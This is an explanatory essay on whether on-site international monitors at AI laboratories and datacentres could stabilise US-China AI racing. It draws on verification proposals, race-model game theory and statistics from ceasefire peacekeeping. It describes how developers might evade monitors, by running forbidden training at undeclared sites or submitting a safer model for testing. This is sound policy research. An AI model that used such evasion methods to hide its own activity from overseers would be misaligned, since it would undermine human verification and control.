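# Could On-Site International Monitors Stabilise Competition Between Leading AI Developers?

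## What would on-site international monitors at AI developers do?

On-site international monitors are a proposed safeguard for agreements about artificial intelligence (AI). These foreign observers would work at a country's leading AI laboratories or datacentres and report whether the developers there keep to agreed limits. Governments have used such observers for decades to watch ceasefire lines and missile factories, but none works at an AI company yet.

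The proposal responds to the fact that frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models, can't see what their rivals are doing. As a result, two rivals may both race even if both would prefer that everyone slow down. Racing means speeding up development, or cutting safety work, for fear that a rival will get ahead. Many employees of frontier companies would like a way out of the race. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts over 1,300 who asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare for pacing automated AI research through international coordination.

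Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the United States may lose a strategic advantage if American companies slow down while Chinese ones carry on at full speed. Wagman adds that if the Chinese government restrains its developers but believes American laboratories are secretly pressing ahead, it has a strong incentive to defect, meaning to break an agreed limit, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage.

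How much on-site monitoring matters depends on how easily cheating can be hidden. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe two extremes. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because nobody could build a fleet in secret. By contrast, states can develop and stockpile cyberweapons in secret, so a robust agreement about making them is out of reach. AI falls between the two because training and running models requires compute, the processing power supplied mainly by specialised chips in datacentres. Satellites can show roughly how big a datacentre is, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

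### What monitors would confirm

A monitor is a third party who observes and reports on whether the parties keep an agreement, and leaves punishment to others. Its reports must come in time to be useful. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say monitors should be very likely to catch a violation before the violator has gained any meaningful lead.

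Monitors would look for different things depending on the limit they were checking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through three claims that one government might want to check about another. The simplest is that chips stay where their owner declared them. Monitors would visit the datacentres, count the chips and put up cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed.

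A cap on training is harder to police. Training is the computation that creates a model, and an agreement might limit how many arithmetic operations a single training run may use. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Monitors might never detect a forbidden run while it is happening. Scher and Thiergart suggest instead that the operator keep a record of what its chips did, which outsiders would check. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This accounting gets harder if an operator can spread one run across many modest sites, and monitors would then have to cover fairly small datacentres as well.

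The remaining claim is that a developer carried out the safety tests it promised. A developer could submit a less dangerous model than the one it uses, so monitors would need to confirm that the two are the same. Even then, Scher and Thiergart concede that the science of such tests is immature, so a monitor could honestly certify that a test took place without knowing whether it would have caught the danger.

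More ambitious limits would give monitors more to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI that far exceeds human ability, potentially for decades, and having states gather their AI chips in declared, monitored facilities. Scher and Thiergart also give the main practical reason for sending people, which is that most of the technical methods they survey need years of research first, whereas inspectors could start counting chips as soon as a government let them in.

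Even diligent monitors at declared sites can only partly reassure a rival, because they can't vouch for sites they haven't been told about. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can easily show what a declared team or building is doing but can hardly show that no others exist. The limited supply of advanced chips helps, since every chip that monitors have accounted for is one less for a secret project.

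### Laboratories and datacentres

On-site monitors could be posted to a developer's laboratory, which holds people, code and research plans, or to a datacentre, which holds chips, power equipment and workloads (the computing jobs that the chips run). The datacentre is often in another city and owned by another company.

According to Wasil and colleagues, inspectors at a datacentre could match chip serial numbers against a declared inventory, read activity logs, add up the total computing power and look for signs of tampering. Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that inspectors relying on their senses would pick up anything highly sensitive there, because what they could see (the layout, hardware and cabling) is mostly what they came to check. They worry more that the world already has millions of specialised AI chips, too many to inspect fully at short intervals.

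Laboratory monitors would review code, interview staff and check that developers apply their safeguards properly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) sets out the boldest version, "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier companies with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They could question employees about a project and use AI agents to search the files for suspicious activity. With that access, they might enforce rules that could not be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research on their own.

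On-site monitors would see developers' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that developers have little secrecy left to protect, because employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, and foreign spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. This argument is the weakest part of the proposal. A government that knows its companies leak will usually try to stop the leak, and read-only access to every code repository would reveal in an afternoon what a spy might need years to collect. Datacentre monitoring is much less intrusive for the host, but it also reveals less. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, a monitor who counts chips would not notice, while a monitor in the laboratory might hear about it in conversation.

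### Standing presence, visits, cameras and auditors

A standing presence means that monitors stay at a site continuously. The arms-control precedent is Votkinsk, a Soviet missile factory where thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of past inspection treaties by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, opens with this case.

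Visiting inspectors are at a site only during inspections. Under the New START nuclear treaty, for example, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. An agreement can also allow challenge inspections, which one party demands at short notice because it suspects another of breaking the agreement. Between visits, inspectors can monitor a site remotely using cameras, tamper-evident seals, satellites and electricity records.

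Several specialists would give resident monitors a secondary role or none. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want continuous remote monitoring of compute as the main layer, with on-site inspection as a backup. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit visits to the largest clusters of chips, where inspectors might open racks at random to check for tampering with the remote equipment. The case for a standing presence therefore must rest on what cameras and scheduled visits miss. A resident monitor can ask about a new locked room, or notice that half a research team has stopped coming to work.

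Private auditors are the arrangement most easily mistaken for international monitors, because they already exist. Six US companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has gone further and created something close to a standing presence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), promised outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. The company had begun working with them by November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and they are allowed to publish their findings without the company's editing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

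These evaluators check one company's promises at that company's invitation. Amodei himself lists coordination with rival governments as a separate and harder step, and Wagman objects that evaluators inside a company solve the problem within the laboratory but not the one between strategic rivals. A Chinese official who suspects an American laboratory of cheating has little reason to trust an auditor the laboratory chose.

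### Who would send them

Monitors could come from the rival state, from neutral states or from an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that the choice of inspectors largely tracked the number of parties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties.

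Inspectors from the rival state are monitors only in a loose sense, because they serve a party to the agreement. Their own government will believe them, which is the main reason to use them, but the host will suspect them of spying. Findings from an international body are harder to dismiss as political, but the body may struggle to hire. Inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Neutral states could lend staff, as they do for United Nations observer missions, if both sides could agree on which states count as neutral in AI.

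As of December 2026, no frontier developer has international monitors on site. The United States and China have discussed an alert system for AI incidents (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), but it would not place outsiders on anyone's premises. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a late-November paper by Chinese and Western researchers, still treats mutual checking as a matter for research, testing and dialogue.

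### Why peacekeeping is a source of evidence

There are no AI monitors to study, but peacekeeping offers a long record of outsiders watching rivals who distrust each other. On 29 May 1948 the UN Security Council called for a truce in Palestine and sent military observers to help supervise it. They became the United Nations Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), the first UN peacekeeping mission, and its observers are still in the region. The UN says its early missions consisted of unarmed observers and lightly armed troops who mainly monitored, reported and built confidence. The first two missions had authorised strengths in the low hundreds, far too few to stop an army.

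Such observers can offer information, as AI monitors would. A ceasefire is an agreement to stop fighting that may leave the underlying dispute unsettled. It resembles a pact between AI rivals in that each side fears the other will use the pause to get ahead. Because the dates when ceasefires begin and collapse can be recorded, researchers have been able to measure whether they last longer when outsiders watch. The comparison is limited because a training run may leave only a log file that the operator controls, whereas troops who cross a line leave tracks and witnesses.

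Four terms from this field recur in the AI debate. A mission's mandate sets out in writing what it may see, report, publish and do. The host is the government on whose territory monitors work and, for AI, also the company on whose premises they work. Consent is the host's formal agreement to the monitors' presence, which it can withdraw. Access is what monitors can actually reach and see day to day. A host can cut access without withdrawing consent, for example by moving sensitive work to a floor that the monitors' badges do not unlock.

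### How to read a hazard ratio

Studies of ceasefires often report their results as a hazard ratio, which is the risk of failure in a given period with some factor present, divided by the risk without it. Suppose 100 ceasefires have monitors and 100 do not. In their first month, 2 of the monitored ceasefires collapse and 10 of the unmonitored ones do. The hazard ratio is 2% divided by 10%, or 0.2, so the monitored ceasefires had an 80% lower risk of failure that month. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio of 2 would mean double the risk.

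The ratio compares risks among ceasefires that are still holding, so it does not directly give the difference in total collapses. If those monthly risks continue for a year, about 72 of the unmonitored ceasefires and about 22 of the monitored ones will have collapsed. That is 70% fewer collapses, and the proportional gap keeps shrinking over time. The ratio also does not measure the initial level of risk, and a fifth of a very high risk may still be unacceptable.

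A worse difficulty is the selection effect, a distortion that arises when monitors go to unusually easy or unusually hard cases. Suppose that monitors have no effect, but that some ceasefires are easy, with a 2% monthly risk of collapse, and others are hard, with a 10% risk. If the United Nations sends monitors only to the easy ones, the ratio of the risk with monitors to the risk without them is again 0.2, and monitors appear to have reduced a risk that was already low. If it sends them only to the hard ones, the ratio is 5, and monitors appear to make collapse more likely.

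Evidence from monitoring AI developers could be distorted in the same way. A developer that already intended to respect a limit has the least to lose by letting monitors in, so compliance at the first monitored sites could be excellent even if the monitors changed nothing.

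## How could watching rivals slow a race, and how could it speed one up?

Unarmed observers on a ceasefire line can't stop an army that has decided to attack, and they seem unnecessary if neither army wants to fight. Fortna (2004) took up this puzzle in *Interstate Peacekeeping* because earlier writers had listed what peacekeepers do without explaining how their presence makes another war less likely.

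Fortna's answer starts from reciprocity, in which each side holds its fire as long as the other does and shoots back if attacked. She argues that this works only under certain conditions. Peace must be worth more in the long run than a surprise attack is worth now. Each side must believe that the other means to keep the peace, or at least that it would detect an attack in time to respond. And the two sides must keep accidents under control, because any stray shot invites return fire. A pact between AI developers would also rest on reciprocity, since each would hold back while the other did and return to racing if the other cheated.

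### What unarmed observers change

Observers make an attack slightly less attractive. They watch military activity near the ceasefire line, which makes a surprise harder to prepare, and their reports can lead others to withdraw diplomatic support, aid or weapons from an attacker. Fortna notes that this publicity hurts most when a state depends on outsiders. At an AI site, a monitor could not halt a forbidden training run, but the developer would have to hide the run from someone who works in the building, or move it to an undeclared site with fewer chips. Publicity would probably be a weak threat, because the United States and China depend on outside support far less than most countries that have hosted peacekeepers.

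Observers also reduce uncertainty about what each side is doing and why. Soldiers usually know when they are under fire, and peacekeepers mostly respond to complaints from the parties. But the parties can't settle who started the fighting, because an attacker has every reason to claim that the other side provoked it. Observers act as a neutral referee in these disputes. A government's consent to observers is also informative, since a government that plans to attack will be less willing to admit people who might notice. Expelling observers is a hostile signal. Similarly, an AI developer accused of breaking a training cap could ask monitors to check its records. However, its consent to monitoring would be a weaker signal than a government's if it could welcome monitors at one datacentre and cheat at another.

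Fortna thinks observers' most important contribution may be to stop accidents from escalating. When a patrol strays over the line, observers can bring the local commanders together before anyone retaliates. A government can also file a complaint instead of having to ignore the incident or shoot back. Fortna describes two borders that had no peacekeepers. Ethiopia and Somalia stopped fighting in 1978, but border clashes grew into serious fighting by February 1987. Clashes between China and Vietnam after their 1979 war also escalated and killed about 3,000 people. We can only guess whether observers would have prevented either escalation.

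A developer could appear to break an agreement by accident, for example if an engineer starts a large training run without permission or software counts the same chips twice. A rival government that heard of this through its spies could easily take it for cheating. With monitors on site, that government could ask for an explanation before drawing a conclusion.

### How good would detection have to be?

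A simple game shows how much monitors would have to catch. Suppose two developers have agreed to hold back. If both keep the pact, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A developer that cheats undetected gets 5. If monitors catch it, both developers return to racing and get 1. Let p be the probability that monitors catch a cheat. Restraint holds if it pays at least as much as cheating pays on average:

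3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p

Restraint is at least as good a choice as cheating when p, the chance that monitors catch a cheat, is at least 0.5. Without detection, cheating has a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for restraint. Both developers then race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The required detection rate, p, rises with the value of cheating undetected. It must be at least 0.83 if undetected cheating is worth 13, and at least 0.98 if it is worth 101. Monitors who can sustain a pact today may therefore fail to do so later, even if they detect cheating just as reliably, because a lead in AI has become more valuable.

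Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. They argue that racing may not serve a state's own interest, because it makes catastrophe more likely and provokes opponents to race too. In the game above, this would mean that the payoff from cheating is less than 3. A developer would then not want to cheat a rival that was holding back, but would still race if it expected the rival to race.

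Some leaders of AI companies talk as if they would prefer mutual restraint. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. Politicians may be harder to reassure. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who did not know whether his country would pause even if the risks became intolerable, because China might carry on. If leaders do prefer mutual restraint, monitors only need to show each side that the other has slowed down, and don't need to deter cheating.

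Monitors also need to detect cheating quickly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. If one firm secretly speeds up while the other is "pacing" (keeping level with safety research), it builds a lead until its rival finds out, and keeps that lead afterwards. If safety research moves at half the speed of all-out development, six months of undetected racing gives the cheating firm a lead equal to three months of all-out development.

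Whether this delay matters depends on the risk. When disaster is unlikely, pacing fails even with fast detection, because each firm earns more by racing, whatever the other does. When disaster is likely enough, pacing can last no matter how slow detection is. At intermediate risk, pacing can last only if firms learn of each other's progress within a certain time. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the research group METR, which tests AI models, could shorten the delay. The intermediate case also helps explain why observers matter at all, which is Fortna's puzzle. Observers can't restrain a party that is set on racing, and a party that fears disaster enough doesn't need them, but many rivals may fall between these extremes.

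Fudenberg and Koh assume that what firms observe is accurate. Real monitors would sometimes report cheating that had not happened. If there is a 5% chance each month that a false alarm ends the pact, its chance of surviving a year is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%. If the monthly chance is 1%, the pact's chance of surviving a year is 89%.

False alarms also make honesty less attractive, because a developer that expects the pact to collapse anyway has less to lose by cheating. Suppose the payoffs in the game cover one year, and a false alarm during that year wipes out the whole benefit of the pact for an honest developer. With a 46% chance of a false alarm, restraint is worth about 2.1 instead of 3, and monitors must catch 73% of cheats instead of 50%. More sensitive monitoring can therefore make cheating more attractive if it catches a few more cheats but raises many more false alarms.

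A procedure for handling accidents could keep an alarm from ending a pact if it let monitors investigate before the rival reacts. If they cleared up four out of every five false alarms in time, a 5% monthly risk of a false alarm ending the pact would fall to 1%.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Older theory suggests that rivals may be safer when they know less about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

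Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. What it thinks of a rival's success depends on how hostile the teams are, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. With no enmity, a rival's success is as good as one's own, and with full enmity it is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability matters because a wide spread of capability leaves less to gain by cutting corners. For two teams, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

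| What each team knows | Full enmity, capability from 0 to 2 | Half enmity, capability from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever a rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. Under full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead (up to a maximum of 1), so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster. The right-hand column shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when rivals are less hostile and skill counts for less. With five teams instead of two, the 42% risk in the left-hand column rises to 67%, so two developers who make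 a pact still face added risk from competitors outside it.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the team with the best score always wins and that teams can't make agreements or respond to each other over time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the first assumption by adding luck. In its model, a state with a small lead will probably win, but the exact probability depends on the "decisiveness" of the race.

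Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead nearly settles the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard can't catch up by cutting corners, while states that learn they are neck and neck both cut corners to get ahead. In one worked example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at about the point where a lead worth a third of the whole range of capability brings victory 95% of the time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high in the final stages of a race, when everyone knows what has to be done. This is a problem for AI monitoring, because governments may become willing to accept monitors only when the finish looks close.

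Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until October 1957, when the Soviet launch of Sputnik publicly showed that the Americans were narrowly behind. They sped up and launched their own satellite four months later. The missile race, by contrast, escalated because of bad information. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American planners believed they were far behind. In fact, by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the Americans had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this build-up. Examples chosen to illustrate a model can't test it, but the missile race is a fair illustration of how an accurate count by outsiders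 could help.

Other work also suggests that laggards deserve attention. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 modelling paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard waits to use a risky technology until it has caught up, provided that it is not very capable or that the rivals are only moderately hostile. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game is thin evidence about governments, but this one suggests that knowing a rival's position and knowing its past behaviour both affect what competitors do.

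### Who is cheating and who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both model what happens when rivals learn who is ahead. Neither model includes an agreement between rivals, whereas monitors would mainly report on compliance with one. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because each state can make its conduct depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Their results are therefore a good reason to limit what monitors report, but not a strong reason to reject monitors altogether.

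Monitors might certify that no training run at a site exceeded the pact's cap, which would reassure a rival without revealing how good the developer's models are. If they also reported that the developer's newest model could solve problems no other model could, they might set off the race that the pact was meant to prevent. A mission's mandate could require monitors to certify compliance with the cap and forbid them to report what the models can do.

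In practice, the separation would be incomplete. Monitors who count chips reveal how much compute a developer has, and inspectors from the rival state would learn more than they wrote down. Weapons inspectors have long faced the same problem of how much a host can safely reveal. Some pacts also work only if the parties know roughly who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, developers promise to keep their capabilities level with safety research, so anyone who checks compliance has to measure capability. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study pacts in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard agrees to stay out of a dangerous field. When the rewards for leading are high, these pacts can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals lies within certain limits.

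Even monitoring that shows only whether a rival has stopped can prolong a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can permanently stop development. Each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection encourages a firm to stop first, because a reasonable rival will see this and follow sooner. But it also shortens the wait for proof that a rival has stopped, which makes a firm more willing to keep racing until it has that proof. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

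In one of the model's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is reasonable. If the model's unit of time is a year, the firms can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive. With faster news, each is tempted to wait for the other, and the agreement fails. Stopping becomes workable again only when news arrives within about seven months. So in this example, moderately good monitoring is worse than very poor monitoring. The model probably exaggerates the danger, because it makes stopping permanent. A real developer that paused and saw no response could start again, so it would risk less by going first.

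### How an AI race differs from a ceasefire

The ceasefire observers Fortna describes can wait for complaints, because the victim of an attack knows about it and observers who arrive afterwards can still help establish who fired first. When a forbidden AI training run begins, rivals feel no effect, and the only trace may be the operator's own log. This makes monitors more valuable at an AI site than on a ceasefire line, because there may be nobody else to raise the alarm. It also makes their work much harder, because monitors who wait for a complaint may never receive one.

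Monitors are also less valuable if a head start in AI is decisive, unless they catch cheating quickly. In the game above, a developer caught cheating gets 1, as if it had gained nothing before it was caught. If the lead it built up raises that payoff to 2, monitors must catch 67% of cheats instead of 50%. If the payoff rises to 3, they must catch every one, and above 3 no detection rate is high enough. Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that AI has no reliable equivalent, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. They would rather block forbidden computations with controls built into the chips than punish violations that may already have done harm.

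*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that differ on how decisive a lead would be. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let any state disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so even a huge lead would not make it safe to invade one. If he is right, states have less to gain from cheating and the monitors' task is easier. Karl Mueller, however, stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects its rival's lead to be decisive may still race, or even attack.

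Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got, and she suggests that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage objects that speed itself makes developers cut corners. Monitors might give states a somewhat clearer view of their rivals' progress without speeding up the race, provided the monitors didn't also show two hostile rivals that they were almost level.

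Monitors should find it easier to settle accidents between AI developers than on a ceasefire line, because developers have more time. Soldiers who wait for an explanation of a stray shot may die while they wait, so a single shot can restart a war. A developer that suspects a rival has breached a training cap can usually wait a few days for monitors to investigate. This advantage may no longer hold once a few days of secret work can produce an important lead.

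The most awkward difference from monitoring a ceasefire is that AI developers may not agree on what counts as restraint. Commanders can mark a ceasefire line on a map, and a cap on training operations is nearly as clear, but a promise to develop AI safely is not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Monitors can't judge compliance when developers disagree about the rules. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that civilian and military AI are often identical in function, so checking a limit on military AI would mean prying into a country's economic and military secrets.

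Monitors are less valuable when limits are vague, because each side can interpret the findings in its own favour, or when checking the limits is intrusive, because each side can refuse access. Negotiators would do better to limit things that monitors can count, such as chips or training operations, even where these match the danger only roughly. But a developer that kept to such a limit could still build something dangerous, and the monitors would correctly report that it had complied.

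## Do ceasefires last longer when outsiders watch them?

Most research suggests that ceasefires last longer when outsiders watch them, although the simplest comparison suggests the opposite. Fortna listed 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997 and followed each one until war resumed or 1997 ended. War resumed after 18 of the 34 ceasefires that had peacekeepers (53%), but after only 3 of the 14 that had none (21%).

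The result reversed once she allowed for how hard each peace was to keep. Other things being equal, the risk of another war was more than 85% lower while peacekeepers were present. She counts lightly armed troops as peacekeepers, but 26 of the 34 cases had only unarmed monitors, the closest match to AI monitors. The risk with unarmed monitors was also about 85% lower.

### Why the raw figures mislead

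To check for a selection effect, Fortna studied where peacekeeping missions went. They were much more likely to follow a draw, which leaves both sides able to fight again, than a victory. No peacekeepers went to the few cases in which the winner abolished the losing state or replaced its government, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. New missions were also more common between evenly matched enemies and after wars with many participants. But they were rarer after wars that had threatened a state's survival, which may be among those after which peace is harder to keep.

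One conflict accounts for most of the gap. Fortna's cases are pairs of states, so a war with several participants appears several times. The Palestine ceasefire of July 1948 counts as five cases, one for each Arab state that was fighting Israel, and all five failed on the same day in October. Sorting her list by conflict gives these figures:

| Ceasefires after which war resumed | With peacekeepers | Without peacekeepers |
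|---|---|---|
| Arab–Israeli conflict | 15 of 17 (88%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| All other conflicts | 3 of 17 (18%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Total | 18 of 34 (53%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |

Peacekeepers look harmful across all the ceasefires combined because half of the ones they watched were in the Arab–Israeli conflict, where nearly every ceasefire failed. Outside that conflict, war resumed about equally often with and without peacekeepers.

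Even in the row for other conflicts, the comparison is biased against peacekeepers, because many of the unwatched ceasefires followed clear victories. Fortna therefore used a statistical model to compare cases that were alike in other respects. The model accounted for how decisively the war ended, how many people it killed, the enemies' earlier disputes, whether they shared a border, how many states fought, and the balance of power at the ceasefire and afterwards. It also included whether the war threatened a state's existence, whether a permanent member of the UN Security Council took part, and whether it was an Arab–Israeli war.

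The model also included how long each ceasefire lasted, whereas the raw percentages count all failures equally. For example, the first Kashmir ceasefire lasted almost 17 years under UN observation before India and Pakistan fought again, while an unobserved ceasefire between Armenia and Azerbaijan collapsed after three weeks in 1992.

Some of Fortna's choices probably made peacekeepers look less effective than they were. She counted the UN observers in the Middle East as present between 1967 and 1973, although they were largely inactive, and three ceasefires failed during that time. She also gave peacekeepers no credit for peace that lasted after they left. Historians are more likely to know about a ceasefire that failed within days if observers were there to record it, so her list may be missing some failed ceasefires that had no observers.

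Fortna's study is better evidence that peacekeepers help than of how much they help. War resumed only 21 times in her data, and she used those cases to estimate the effects of about a dozen factors. Several of the cases are near-duplicates, as in 1948, although she adjusted her margins of error for this. When she added demilitarised zones and arms-control measures to the model, the estimated benefit of peacekeepers stayed the same but was sometimes no longer statistically significant.

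### Why the cause remains in doubt

Statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure, and they can't measure a government's private wish for peace. Judging by the factors Fortna could measure, missions seem to have gone to the harder cases, but the factors she couldn't measure may have made peace more likely in those cases.

Her own theory makes this problem worse. If consent is a sign of peaceful intentions, as she argues, the governments that accept monitors are more peaceful than those that refuse, and some of the 85% reflects that difference. Both explanations can be true, because a peaceful government with no other way to prove its intentions benefits from being able to admit monitors.

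The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, something that affects whether monitors go to a ceasefire but has no other connection with how long the ceasefire lasts. For example, if the United Nations had run short of observers in certain years for reasons unrelated to the wars then ending, a researcher could compare the ceasefires of those years with the rest, because the shortage would act a little like a lottery. Fortna found no such variable, because almost everything that influences where peacekeepers go may also influence whether peace lasts. As far as she knew in 2004, nobody had yet adapted the method to studies of duration either. She calls her own procedure a "somewhat clumsier version" of it.

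### Peace after civil wars

Fortna asked the same question about civil wars in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* She studied 115 spells of peace up to the end of 1999, and counted a spell as a failure if the same parties went back to war. Peace failed in 39% of the 41 cases with peacekeepers and 42% of the 74 cases without them. These rates are almost the same, but there is again reason to distrust the comparison, because peacekeepers went to 78% of the wars that ended in an informal truce and only 11% of those that one side won.

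Simply splitting the wars by outcome gives a different result. Among wars that ended without a clear winner after the Cold War, fighting resumed in 8 of the 16 cases without UN peacekeepers (50%) and in 8 of the 23 cases with them (35%).

With the full set of controls, the hazard ratio for the whole period was 0.68, a risk about a third lower, but this result was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Fortna's margin of error implies a plausible range from about 0.3 to 1.7, which includes both a large benefit and considerable harm. For the years after 1989, the ratio was 0.32, a risk 68% lower, and this result was significant. Its plausible range still runs from about 0.1 to just under 1, so peacekeepers almost certainly reduced the risk in those years, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

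Fortna had a good reason for this split, which might otherwise look like a search through the data for a result. During the Cold War, outsiders seldom tried to keep the peace inside a country. They sent only 7 of the 41 missions before 1989, and most of those were meant to stop a civil war from drawing in the great powers or to help a colony become independent. Preventing another civil war became the main purpose only afterwards.

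She also ran a version crediting peacekeepers with peace that lasted after they left. The hazard ratio after 1989 then fell to 0.16. This version is also flawed, because it counts a ceasefire that collapses before peacekeepers can arrive as one without peacekeepers, which makes unwatched ceasefires look worse.

The civil-war data are a poor guide to monitoring in powerful countries, because missions that depended on consent rarely went to countries with large armies. China and Russia hosted none, and India, Nigeria, Mexico and the Philippines also resisted peacekeepers in their own civil wars while taking part in missions elsewhere. Any AI agreement that mattered would have to place monitors in such countries. Fortna's models also explained less than half of the variation in where missions went, so unmeasured causes could account for much of it.

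### Studies that disagree, and newer data

According to Fortna, Suzanne Werner studied wars between states from 1816 to 1992 and reached the opposite conclusion, that peace was more likely to fail when outsiders undertook to enforce it. Werner counted peacekeeping as a form of enforcement. She suspected the finding was spurious, because outsiders tend to step in when peace is most precarious. Fortna adds that peacekeeping hardly existed before the Second World War, so most of the period Werner studied can't be used to test its effect.

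Older work on the United Nations was also discouraging. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and Michael Brecher found that UN involvement in a crisis did not affect whether the same states had another within five years, and Paul Diehl and colleagues found no significant effect on later conflict. Fortna objects that Wilkenfeld and Brecher ignored their own finding that the UN takes on the most serious crises. Diehl and colleagues did control for the severity of the conflict, but they also controlled for the level of UN involvement, whose effect they were trying to assess.

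Fortna reports that Amitabh Dubey found in 2002 that peacekeeping had no significant effect on how long peace lasted after civil wars. This result is harder to dismiss because he and Fortna worked from the same basic list of wars, and she adapted a version of the data that he supplied. But her own estimate for the whole period isn't significant either, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Her case depends on the claim that peacekeeping changed in 1989, and without it her answer is roughly the same as Dubey's.

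Later research, reviewed in *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (Verjee, 2025), has mostly favoured Fortna. Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher found in 2021 that monitored ceasefires in civil wars also tend to last longer. Clayton reported in 2025 that the presence of outside monitors correlated more strongly with how long a ceasefire lasted than any other factor did.

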